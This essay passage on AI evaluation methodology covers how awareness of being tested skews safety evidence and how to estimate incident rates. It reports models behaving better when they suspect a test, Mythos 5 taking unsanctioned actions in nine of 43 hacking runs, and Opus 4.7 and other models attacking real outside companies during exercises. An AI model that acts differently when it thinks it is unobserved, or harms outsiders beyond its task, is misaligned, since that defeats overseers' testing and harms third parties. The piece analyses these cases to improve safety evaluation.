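A model might behave perfectly whenever it suspects a test and misbehave half the time when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, it will misbehave in only 2% of them, and it has a 13% chance of getting through 100 runs without misbehaving. If it suspects a test in only 2% of runs, its chance of getting through even ten is about 0.1%. Ten clean runs from a model that rarely suspects a test can therefore be much better evidence of safety than 100 from one that usually does.

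A model may suspect that it is being tested without being convinced, and it may behave the same way in either case. The question is how much the suspicion changes its behaviour. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026), cheema argues that Anthropic has said too little about this. The company's automated review judged that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice in 43% of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, but cheema found little or no estimate of whether the model behaved better or worse as a result.

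Suspicion can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that decides nothing in an exercise is real may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so its 32% attack rate may overstate what it would do outside a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend taking such misbehaviour seriously, partly because some models say they are in a simulation when they are in real use. Mythos 5 made this mistake in the July incident.

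### Rare incidents and common tendencies

A few striking incidents are weak evidence of how often a model acts on a tendency. When Anthropic disclosed its first three incidents, it cautioned that they "were not part of a controlled, experimental comparison" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies*). It noted that only one of the models had recognised a real target and stopped unprompted. The caution was sensible, because in later replays that model usually carried on.

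Anthropic had found the three incidents in 141,006 evaluation runs, or about one in 47,000. In August it found a fourth, also from a cybersecurity exercise, among transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found the same four incidents, but no others of similar severity. Most of these transcripts probably gave the model no opportunity to attack an outsider, because the incidents required a hacking task and an accidental connection to the internet. Four in 481 million is therefore not the chance that a model attacks an outsider when it can. The wider search could also have missed some cases, as the first one did.

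The UK test gives a more useful figure because the testers ran Mythos 5 on the exercise many times. The model took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs, or 21%. If the runs were independent, the 95% confidence interval is about 11% to 35%. This estimate applies only to hacking exercises with internet access and without the usual safeguards, and some of the actions counted were less serious than the attack on the maintainer.

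Repeated misbehaviour may also have a single cause in the test. The Opus 4.7 incident consisted of four runs of the same exercise, and in each one the model mistook the same real company for the fictional one. This is good evidence that the mistake was not a one-off, but an exercise with less similar company names might have produced no attacks on outsiders. To estimate how often Opus 4.7 attacks outsiders, researchers would need to run many different exercises and count the runs in which it could have attacked an outsider but did not.
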